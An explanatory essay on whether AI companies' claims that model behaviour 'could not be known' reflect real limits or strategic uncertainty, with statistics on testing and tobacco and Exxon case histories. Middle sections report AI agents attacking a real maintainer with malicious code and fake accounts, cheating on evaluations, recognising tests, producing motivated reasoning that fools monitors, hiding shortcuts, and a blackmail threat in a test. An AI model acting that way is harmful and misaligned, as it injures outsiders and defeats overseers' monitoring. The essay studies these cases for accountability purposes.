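# Telling genuine epistemic limits apart from strategic uncertainty in AI accountability

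## What does it mean to say that an AI model's behaviour cannot be known?

When an AI system gives dangerous advice, invents a fact or treats one group of people worse than another, someone usually asks the company behind it what it knew beforehand. Companies often reply with an unknowability claim, a statement that nobody could have known, predicted or explained what the system did. Some of these claims are true, but others exaggerate a real difficulty or are true only because nobody checked.

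These claims matter in accountability, liability, audits and regulation because what a company could have known about its AI system affects what others can fairly demand of it. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to people who can impose consequences for it. Liability is the legal obligation to remedy a harm, usually by paying for it. An audit is an examination of a system against a stated standard, by the company's own staff or by outsiders. Regulation consists of rules that public authorities make and enforce, often to prevent harm before it happens.

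### How a language model produces an answer

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a program that predicts text. Its output depends on billions or even trillions of numbers called parameters. Researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, so they start with random ones and have the model predict the next word after a snippet of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. In a second stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward the outputs that people prefer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Finally, they build a product around the model, which may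 include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software then picks one, usually at random but weighted by probability, so if "safe" has a probability of 70%, it is picked about seven times in ten. The software adds the chosen word to the text and runs the model again for the next one, a procedure called sampling. One early pick can change the rest of an answer, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness, or make the software always pick the most likely word. Many keep some randomness because it makes the text more varied.

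Nobody writes a generative model's answers, or rules for the answers, line by line. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts these models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a generative model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei credits to a co-founder, Chris Olah. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise describes the strategies that models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers. The developers can read every parameter, but as Quanta Magazine points out, the numbers do not explain the model's behaviour, and they are little help in predicting how it will respond to a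 new prompt.

Being unable to explain a model's output is a real gap in knowledge, though a narrower one than it may sound. Somebody who asks a chatbot the same question a thousand times can learn how often it answers wrongly without understanding any of its parameters. According to a post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), the philosopher Paul Humphreys realised about thirty years ago that a network can be inscrutable and still be useful for gaining knowledge. Explaining a behaviour, predicting it and knowing that it occurs are different things. Very often we cannot explain why a model said something, but that does not establish that we could not have known it would.

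### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes tells customers that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. Before anyone has tested the chatbot, uncertainty about how often it makes this mistake is epistemic, meaning that more research, testing or access could reduce it. But however much the pharmacy learns about the system, some uncertainty will remain about whether the chatbot will make the mistake with the next customer who asks, because that depends on chance. This is called stochastic uncertainty, though statisticians more often call it aleatory.

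If the chatbot makes the mistake at random in one of every 10,000 conversations about these medicines, and a million customers ask, the pharmacy should expect about 100 wrong answers. The chance of no wrong answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of conversations. Here that is roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. With adequate testing, the pharmacy could have been almost certain that some customers would get the bad advice, even though it could not have known that this particular customer would.

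Even the randomness in the chatbot's answers is partly a matter of choice. The developer or the pharmacy decides how much to allow, and either can keep a record of what the chatbot said. When a company blames randomness for a surprising answer, that randomness often depends on a setting the company controls.

### Five reasons for not knowing

The pharmacy said, "We could not have known it would say that." Whether that is true depends on why the pharmacy did not know, and there are at least five possible reasons.

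The statement may mean that the chatbot's output was unknowable in principle. With sampling switched on, nobody could have predicted exactly which words this customer would see. That is true but almost uninformative, since it applies to every sentence the chatbot has produced, good or bad.

The answer may instead lie beyond current science. Perhaps the error comes from a pattern in the parameters that no existing method can detect, and no sensible test would have triggered the error. The uncertainty is then epistemic, since later research might remove it, but nobody could have removed it in time. This is the clearest case of a genuine epistemic limit, meaning something the speaker does not know and could not have found out with reasonable effort at the time. Such limits may be temporary. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, will become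 a reliable way of diagnosing their problems within five to ten years.

The pharmacy would struggle to show that its case belongs here. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, Alexandra Frye borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance (what we know we don't know) and opaque ignorance (what we cannot yet imagine). Chatbots are well known for confidently making things up. A pharmacy may not know which pair of medicines its chatbot will get wrong, but it knows that the chatbot might get some pair wrong, which is enough to start testing.

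Testing may have been too expensive, though. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 error at least once, the pharmacy needs about 30,000 trials; for a one-in-ten-million error, it needs about 30 million. Those trials cover only one question in one wording, and someone has to grade the answers. The testing also has to be repeated. On the podcast Reimagining the Internet (*Alondra Nelson, Biden's Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*), the sociologist Alondra Nelson called auditing work that "never stops", because training data and parameters change, sometimes by the day. "We could not have known" may therefore mean "it would have cost more than the danger justified". That can be a good defence, but it is a judgement about money and risk, and the company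 making it ought to be able to give the figures.

The knowledge may also exist but be unavailable to the person asking. The pharmacy probably bought its model from a developer. If the developer had found errors about medicines in its own tests and kept the results to itself, the pharmacy's statement could be true, but the same statement from the developer would be false, because "we" would refer to a different organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the poor understanding of models' inner workings as a technical difficulty and developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary as an institutional one. It also acknowledges that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets.

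Finally, perhaps no one at the pharmacy or the developer ever asked the chatbot about combining medicines. They could then truthfully say that they did not know, but not that they could not have known. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on how to measure what a company knows, draws finer legal distinctions. It separates a passive failure to inquire, which is negligence, from wilful blindness, where a firm is aware that something is very probably so and deliberately avoids confirming it. Between them is constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a party that should have found out, for instance by putting reasonable systems in place. The paper's proposed measure depends on how quick and reliable the available check was. When the expected time to run it is far below a set limit and its error rate is close to zero, the firm's knowledge score approaches 1, meaning that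 the firm effectively knew.

The measure is useful here because it distinguishes "too costly" from "never looked for". The company did not run the test in either case, but an outsider can work out afterwards what it would have cost. Testing the chatbot on a published list of dangerous drug combinations would have taken an afternoon and cost little, while thirty million graded conversations would have been expensive.

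Only the first of the five reasons involves stochastic uncertainty. The other four are epistemic, and very different people are accountable depending on which one applies. A speaker can say that a model's behaviour "cannot be known" for any of the five reasons, and can switch between them without changing the wording.

### Algorithmic agnotology

Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a former acting director of the White House science office, thinks that AI companies benefit from this slide. She has developed the argument in lectures since March 2025 under the name "algorithmic agnotology". According to the abstract in Harvard History of Science's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she argues that companies blur epistemic uncertainty, "what could be known with more research", with stochastic uncertainty, "what is inherently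 unknowable", and so present a strategy of opacity as a technical inevitability. The announcement of an earlier version, the Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), lists some of the methods: technical obscurantism, selective transparency, and framing AI's limitations as mysterious rather than systemic.

Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. *Agnotology the study of the willful production of ignorance* (Chapman, 2025) credits the historian of science Robert Proctor with coining the word. Proctor set out the idea in the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008). He complained that philosophers have a whole field devoted to knowledge and hardly a word for its absence, although lawyers in product liability suits constantly ask "Who knew what, and when?" The chapter describes three kinds of ignorance. The first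 is a native state, which consists of what science has not yet found out. The second results from selection. Researchers always study some things rather than others, and what they pass over may stay unknown without anyone having decided to suppress it. The third is a strategic ploy, in which somebody deliberately creates or maintains ignorance. Proctor's examples of this kind include trade secrets and the tobacco industry's campaign to create doubt about smoking.

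Nelson applies this last idea to AI. *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (Society + Technology at UW, 2025) reports that Nelson explicitly drew the parallel with tobacco and fossil fuels in Seattle. Proctor's middle category may fit many AI cases better. A developer that tests its models for coding skill but never for advice about medicines has chosen what to find out about them. Proctor concedes that the boundary between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is not always clear.

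Nelson (2026), in the *Field Theory* essay, accepts that machine-learning systems can produce outputs their developers did not anticipate, and the abstract for Boston University's *2025 Morris Lecture* (2025) acknowledges that algorithms deepen the "black box" of knowledge "perhaps to the point of inscrutability". But Nelson argues that opacity is also "a political and economic strategy", which persists because it is profitable. This is plausible for training data and test results, but less convincing for the inner workings of models, where opacity loses companies sales. Amodei notes that it keeps AI out of mortgage assessment altogether, because the law requires explainable decisions there.

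Nelson's evidence is also limited. By Nelson's own description, the analysis draws on company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature. These sources can show what companies said, but they are much weaker evidence of what the companies knew at the time. Proctor, by contrast, could quote a tobacco company's internal memo. The charge of blurring also does not fit every statement from the industry. Amodei's essay, as frank an admission of ignorance as any developer has published, treats that ignorance as a gap that research can close, which makes it epistemic. Nelson's definition of stochastic uncertainty arguably concedes too much to companies, because only the single outcome remains unknowable. Anyone can measure the rate by testing, as with the pharmacy's hundred wrong answers.

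Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, makes a related charge in *The Black Box Myth* (2025), arguing that talk of black boxes breeds "useful confusion about what can and cannot be known". Salvaggio grants that Amodei speaks accurately about the inside of the network, but distinguishes interpretability from transparency. Transparency means publishing the training data, the criteria for choosing it, the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model, usually hidden from users) and any changes the company makes to a user's text before the model receives it or to the answer before the user sees it. These all reflect decisions that people made and could disclose immediately. Salvaggio's example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised as a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Salvaggio attributes much of its distinctive character to one line of plain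 English in a hidden prompt.

Salvaggio is less convincing in suggesting that the rest is also fairly well understood, on the grounds that what appears most often in the training data appears most often in the output. Researchers with full access to a model's internals still find surprises. Quanta Magazine describes models that follow different procedures for slight variations of one task, and models in which other components take over when researchers switch one off. The distinction between interpretability and transparency still holds, because a company can publish its system prompt without understanding any of the model's parameters.

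### Truth and motive

The main difficulty is that a true claim of ignorance can still serve the person who makes it. Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty that someone asserts, exaggerates or leaves unresolved because it is useful, and it need not involve a falsehood. Honest scientists often call for "more research", and Galison and Proctor observe that tobacco companies could claim to be acting in the name of science when they made the same call.

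Amodei's essay shows how closely genuine epistemic limits and strategic uncertainty can be linked. Its central claim, that developers do not understand how their models work, has wide support from researchers with no stake in Anthropic. Amodei then argues that because the tools for inspecting models' internals are immature, it would make no sense at this stage for governments to require companies to use them, and he recommends lighter rules on disclosure instead. This conclusion suits an AI company, but it may also be right. Its convenience is not evidence against the claim that developers do not understand their models, though that claim is not enough on its own to justify the policy.

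A claim that something could not have been known can also be sincere but false. An engineer at the pharmacy may sincerely say that nobody could have foreseen the bad advice, when an afternoon of testing would have revealed it. To check the claim, an investigator needs to know which tests existed at the time, what they cost and what they would have shown. Establishing why the company made the claim requires its emails, its memos and some idea of what it stood to gain.

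## Which limits on knowledge of AI models are real?

Companies cite some obstacles that would have stopped anyone and others that they could have overcome with more money, better records or a different software setting. An investigator has to tell the two apart. Randomness is the easiest obstacle to point to, because anyone can see it by asking a chatbot the same question twice.

### Random answers

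Sampling makes a single answer unpredictable, but testers can measure how often the answer is wrong. For a common error, they need fairly few trials. If they ask the pharmacy's chatbot the same question 1,000 times and get 50 wrong answers, the error rate for that question is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Four times as many trials would halve that margin.

Some of the variation is unintended. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero should make a model answer the same question the same way every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which an openly available model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces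 of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Thinking Machines found that the answers varied because the number of other people using the server varied. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The order of the steps can change the result because computers round. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, since the 0.1 is lost in the rounding, but if it subtracts first it gets 0.1. Tiny differences in rounding occasionally tip the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. The usual explanation was that the chips do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that the calculations that produce a model's answer come out the same every time if the server receives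 exactly the same set of requests. When the engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slows the model down. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26. Improving one component reduced that to 42. A company may have a good commercial reason not to accept the delay, but it can't describe the variation as inherent in the technology. The choice matters most after something has gone wrong, because exact replay would let an investigator recreate the answer a customer received. Deliberate randomness need not prevent this. Software usually generates it from a starting number, the seed, which the operator can save along with the model version and the customer's message.

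Removing the randomness would not make the chatbot safer. If it gave a wrong answer about a pair of medicines, it would give that same answer to every customer who typed the same words.

### Rare failures

Suppose the pharmacy runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous answers. The ceiling on the true failure rate *p* follows from the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the pharmacy can rule out any failure rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

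(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 0.03%, which allows up to 300 dangerous answers in a million conversations. The true number could be lower, even zero. A company could report the same evidence as "no failures in 10,000 tests" or as "up to 300 failures per million conversations", but the second is more useful to a pharmacist.

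The rule depends on conditions that testers often fail to meet. If the pharmacy asks 100 questions 100 times each, it gets 10,000 results from only 100 questions. For customers who ask something else, the relevant *n* is closer to 100, which gives a ceiling of 3%. The ceiling also doubles if the grader misses half of the dangerous answers.

The most serious problem arises when the tests do not resemble real use. If 2% of customers write in a way that none of the tests covered, perhaps with foreign brand names, and the chatbot gives them dangerous advice 5% of the time, those customers alone will receive 1,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations, more than three times the supposed maximum. More tests of the same kind would only make the pharmacy more confident in the wrong figure.

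Researchers can learn about rare failures before they happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each test question, even if it gave none in the test. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers could extrapolate to as many as 1,000 times more questions than they had tested. The method weakens the excuse that a failure was too rare to find. However, it assumes that future questions come from the same source as the tested ones, so it would not have helped with the foreign brand names.

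Old records can also reveal failures that no one designed a test for, if somebody kept the records and searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth among relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

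Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that would be a misleading failure rate because in many of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which it could have done so. A company that is free to choose a different denominator can make almost any failure look rare.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

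A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to test. Testing therefore cannot establish that a chatbot will never fail.

Testers can still cover the messages that matter most. For the pharmacy, 500 dangerous combinations of medicines in 20 wordings and five languages make 50,000 questions, which software can send and largely grade. Testers can also search deliberately for prompts that cause failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a system's safeguards on many different requests. AISI reported in February 2026 that the technique worked against the best-defended systems.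 Sampling customers' messages would almost never turn up such prompts. AISI also reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a message affects how sycophantic the reply is, so testers have good reason to vary their wording.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, and each step changes what it encounters next. A tester can list the dangerous pairs of medicines to ask a chatbot about, but can't list every route an agent might take through the internet.

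### What AISI could reconstruct after its July incident

AISI had this problem itself in July 2026. Over four days, it tested seven models on two cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs. Ten of those runs included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into approving it. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems,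 according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Nobody could reasonably have predicted that Mythos 5 would pick this maintainer and this plan, but there had been warnings of the general danger. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When Anthropic reviewed the four incidents in its own tests, it identified biased reasoning and recklessness as recurring problems. It acknowledged that it had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. These warnings were only partial, because cheating on a test is much less alarming than attacking a stranger. But cutting off internet access would have protected the maintainer even if nobody had foreseen any danger, and AISI no longer leaves access on by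 default.

Because AISI had kept the transcript, its researchers could go back to the moment before the attack. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

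After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the test's scope. Yet even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. These results count strongly against the explanation most favorable to the model, that it simply lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. The researchers got these results by changing the information available to the model and observing its behavior, without having to understand its parameters.

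They also tested how widespread the behaviour was, using 100 simulated scenarios that they could run repeatedly. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Two of the eight models never did. Much of what looked like a freak event in July therefore had a measurable frequency.

Other parts of the incident remained unclear. According to AISI's technical report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured completing the task over respecting its limits, but they call their evidence "relatively indirect" because they lacked information about the training. Anthropic has that information, so it could check more of the possible causes than AISI could, though it may not be able to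 explain the behaviour either.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI's simulations, like almost all tests of advanced models, are affected by evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will produce reassuring results that are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. As AISI has pointed out, this makes it much harder to determine what a model will do than what it can do.

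The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of samples, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or merely better at spotting the test.

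Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated. They were simulated, so the model may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet. A developer could use this to dismiss a bad result. The researchers advise evaluators not to accept that argument, and to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this advice because Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated when they were real.

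Testers can make their simulations more realistic and compare the results with records of actual use, but hiding a test completely is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent confined to its research platform had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. Developers also know about the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At present, nobody can fully guarantee a model's behaviour in use from a clean test result. A company that knows this and still advertises the clean result, without mentioning that the model may have recognised the test, is overstating what it knows. This is the opposite fault from claiming that a model's behaviour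 is unknowable, though the same company could make that claim later.

### Explanations and written reasoning

Like Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has admitted that developers cannot fully explain their models. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," he told a summit in 2024, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios also describes a safety test in which Claude, with access to fictional emails, threatened to expose an engineer's supposed affair. Anthropic could not fully explain the threat, but it knew from the test that the model could make one, and it published the result.

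Without knowing what caused a failure, a developer can't be sure that a repair has removed it rather than just hidden it from the tests. Behavioural experiments can identify some causes. If a chatbot's advice changes when a tester alters only the customer's age, then age affects the advice, whatever happens inside the network. Explaining how it does so requires better interpretability tools and access to the model's internals and training records, which outside investigators often lack.

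Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text seems to explain a model's behavior in a way that its parameters do not. AISI's researchers describe it as crucial to understanding their incident, but they warn that it comes from the model under investigation and that they have no clear way to verify it.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning". A monitor that reads the reasoning may accept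 the excuse, and they note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents.

Direct questions are not a dependable substitute. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

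Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable without intending to. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Someone reading only the reasoning would think the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

A developer may truthfully report that it found no sign of trouble in a model's reasoning when its own training has made that reasoning unreliable as evidence. To judge the report, an investigator has to know whether the developer trained on the reasoning and whether it compared the reasoning with what the model did.

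### Do the impossibility proofs settle the matter?

Some computer scientists argue that AI is unpredictable as a matter of logic. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

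The proof relies on the claim that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system, which is questionable. Someone with an exact copy of the system could run it and see its decisions without becoming any smarter. A defender of the proof might reply that this is using the system's intelligence rather than predicting its decisions. That reply hardly matters for accountability, because a company that can run a copy of its product before release has the means to find out what it does.

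The proof also concerns precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, which accountability seldom requires. Yampolskiy observes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make on each turn, but could predict that it would try to win. He explicitly accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. A regulator who asks how often the pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice about known combinations of medicines is asking for a statistical prediction.

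A second argument comes from undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure can give the correct answer in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as ever producing a particular output. Engineers can still prove things about individual programs, as they do when they verify safety-critical software.

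The theorem also relies on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A chatbot that accepts messages of limited length and has to stop after a set number of words can have only finitely many conversations. In principle someone could check them all, but there are far too many, so the limit is practical rather than logical. This argument applies less clearly to an agent on the open internet, because its inputs include whatever the rest of the world does.

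Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian describe limits on anyone's ability to verify that code will always behave well "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior". That exception is the practical answer, because testers execute code and observe its behaviour.

These arguments support the modest conclusion that testing cannot guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so it would be unfair to demand such a guarantee. But they do not excuse a company that never measured one foreseeable kind of harm in one product.

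The table sorts the limits by the five reasons for not knowing. Some could fit in more than one row, because the developer may have information that outsiders can't get.

| Reason for not knowing | Limits that fit it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowable in principle | The exact wording of one randomly drawn answer; a single method for settling how every possible program behaves | Nothing beforehand, though a saved seed and exact replay can recreate an answer afterwards |
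| Beyond current science | The full cause of an output; whether written reasoning reflects that cause; whether a model that recognises tests behaves the same way in use | Better interpretability tools, more realistic tests, comparison with records of use |
| Too costly to find out | Failures much rarer than the number of affordable tests can reveal; every possible input | Forecasts from smaller samples, targeted searches, cheaper grading |
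| Known to someone else | Training methods, internal test results and transcripts that a developer holds | Disclosure, or access for outside investigators |
| Never looked for | Error rates on obvious questions; failures in transcripts that nobody has searched | Ordinary tests, saved records and a search through them |

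## What do past disputes over scientific doubt show?

When an AI company says it could not have known something, outsiders rarely have the files needed to check the claim. They do have such files for some older industries, so courts and historians can compare what a company's scientists wrote in a given year with what its executives told the public at the time.

### Tobacco

By the end of 1953, newspapers were reporting the dangers of cigarettes, Reader's Digest had published "Cancer by the Carton", and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The presidents of five US cigarette companies met to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954, the companies published a full-page advertisement across the country, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", telling readers that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer and that more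 research was needed. In *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), an appeal ruling in the US government's fraud case against the industry, the D.C. Circuit describes how the companies maintained this "open question" position for more than forty years.

In 1954, the tobacco companies' claim that smoking had not been proven to cause lung cancer was arguable. In the trial judgment in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Gladys Kessler (2006) found that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, when the Surgeon General's report established one. But she also found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally during those years while denying it in public. They kept the same position for decades after the scientific question was settled.

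There was detailed evidence of what the tobacco companies knew. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he never met a colleague there who said smoking did not cause disease. In 1971 the company's president denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. The public relations chief of the Tobacco Institute, a trade body, warned its president that a court might find that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

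The most famous document, a 1969 memo from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, is weaker evidence than these. Its author wrote "Doubt is our product", explaining that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author was probably a brand marketing supervisor, and the company went on to test cigarette advertisements containing text about smoking and disease. A list of objectives filed next to the memo calls the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". The memo therefore proves that the company planned to create doubt, but not that its author knew the doubt was unfounded. Farone's testimony is much better evidence of such knowledge.

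Some of the tobacco industry's strategy required no false statements. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, a Tobacco Institute publicist described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and calling for objective research.

The appeal judges explained that a court can infer an intention to deceive without a confession when a company's researchers repeatedly reach a conclusion, staff accept it in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly states the opposite. The judges doubted that a court could establish intent by adding together what different employees knew, but they found the evidence about the executives themselves sufficient. In a passage quoted by Snus News (2009), they wrote that the executives' statements were not "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". However, the government failed to prove that the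 companies had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

Outsiders learned all this through leaks and lawsuits. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of articles on the Brown & Williamson papers, drew on documents from an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive's private papers. Litigation then forced the release of far more, and six million documents became public in 1998, according to Hirschhorn's *The Tobacco Industry Documents*. Other documents may never have reached a court. The trial court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million in 2004 because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

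Once doubt about the harms of smoking was no longer credible, the tobacco industry changed its defence. In *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (Medical Xpress, 2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes companies telling courts that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's case is unusual because its scientists made numerical forecasts, which later researchers could check. In 2015, journalists uncovered internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected every publicly available internal document on the subject that they knew of, 32 in all, along with 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists.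 Twelve of these documents contained 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections and taken the other four from outside research.

The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures recorded afterwards, up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the predicted and observed trends was consistent with zero at 95% confidence. Ten of the 16 passed. A projection can also miss because its author misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit, which is a mistake about economics rather than climate. When the researchers corrected for this, 12 of the 16 passed. Counting several scenarios in one graph as a single projection gives proportions as high as 83%.

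The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists from roughly the same period averaged 0.19°C. The researchers also calculated skill scores, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. The company's projections averaged 67%, and the independent ones 69%.

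Despite these figures, the company's leaders told the public that such forecasts were impossible. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that "we do not really know" how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C. The company's scientists had acknowledged an uncertainty of about 21% either way, but their range excluded zero human-caused warming. A 1988 internal memo had recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions".

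The comparison with independent scientists makes it less likely that Exxon's accurate forecasts were lucky guesses, because it shows that the company's researchers were working with the best knowledge of their time. It is less clear how much of their work was secret, since five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed publications that anyone could have read. The company's fault was mainly that its leaders contradicted its own published and unpublished science. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to divest from them. Their method limits the effect of any bias, since they tested every projection they could find and other researchers can repeat the calculation.

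### PFAS

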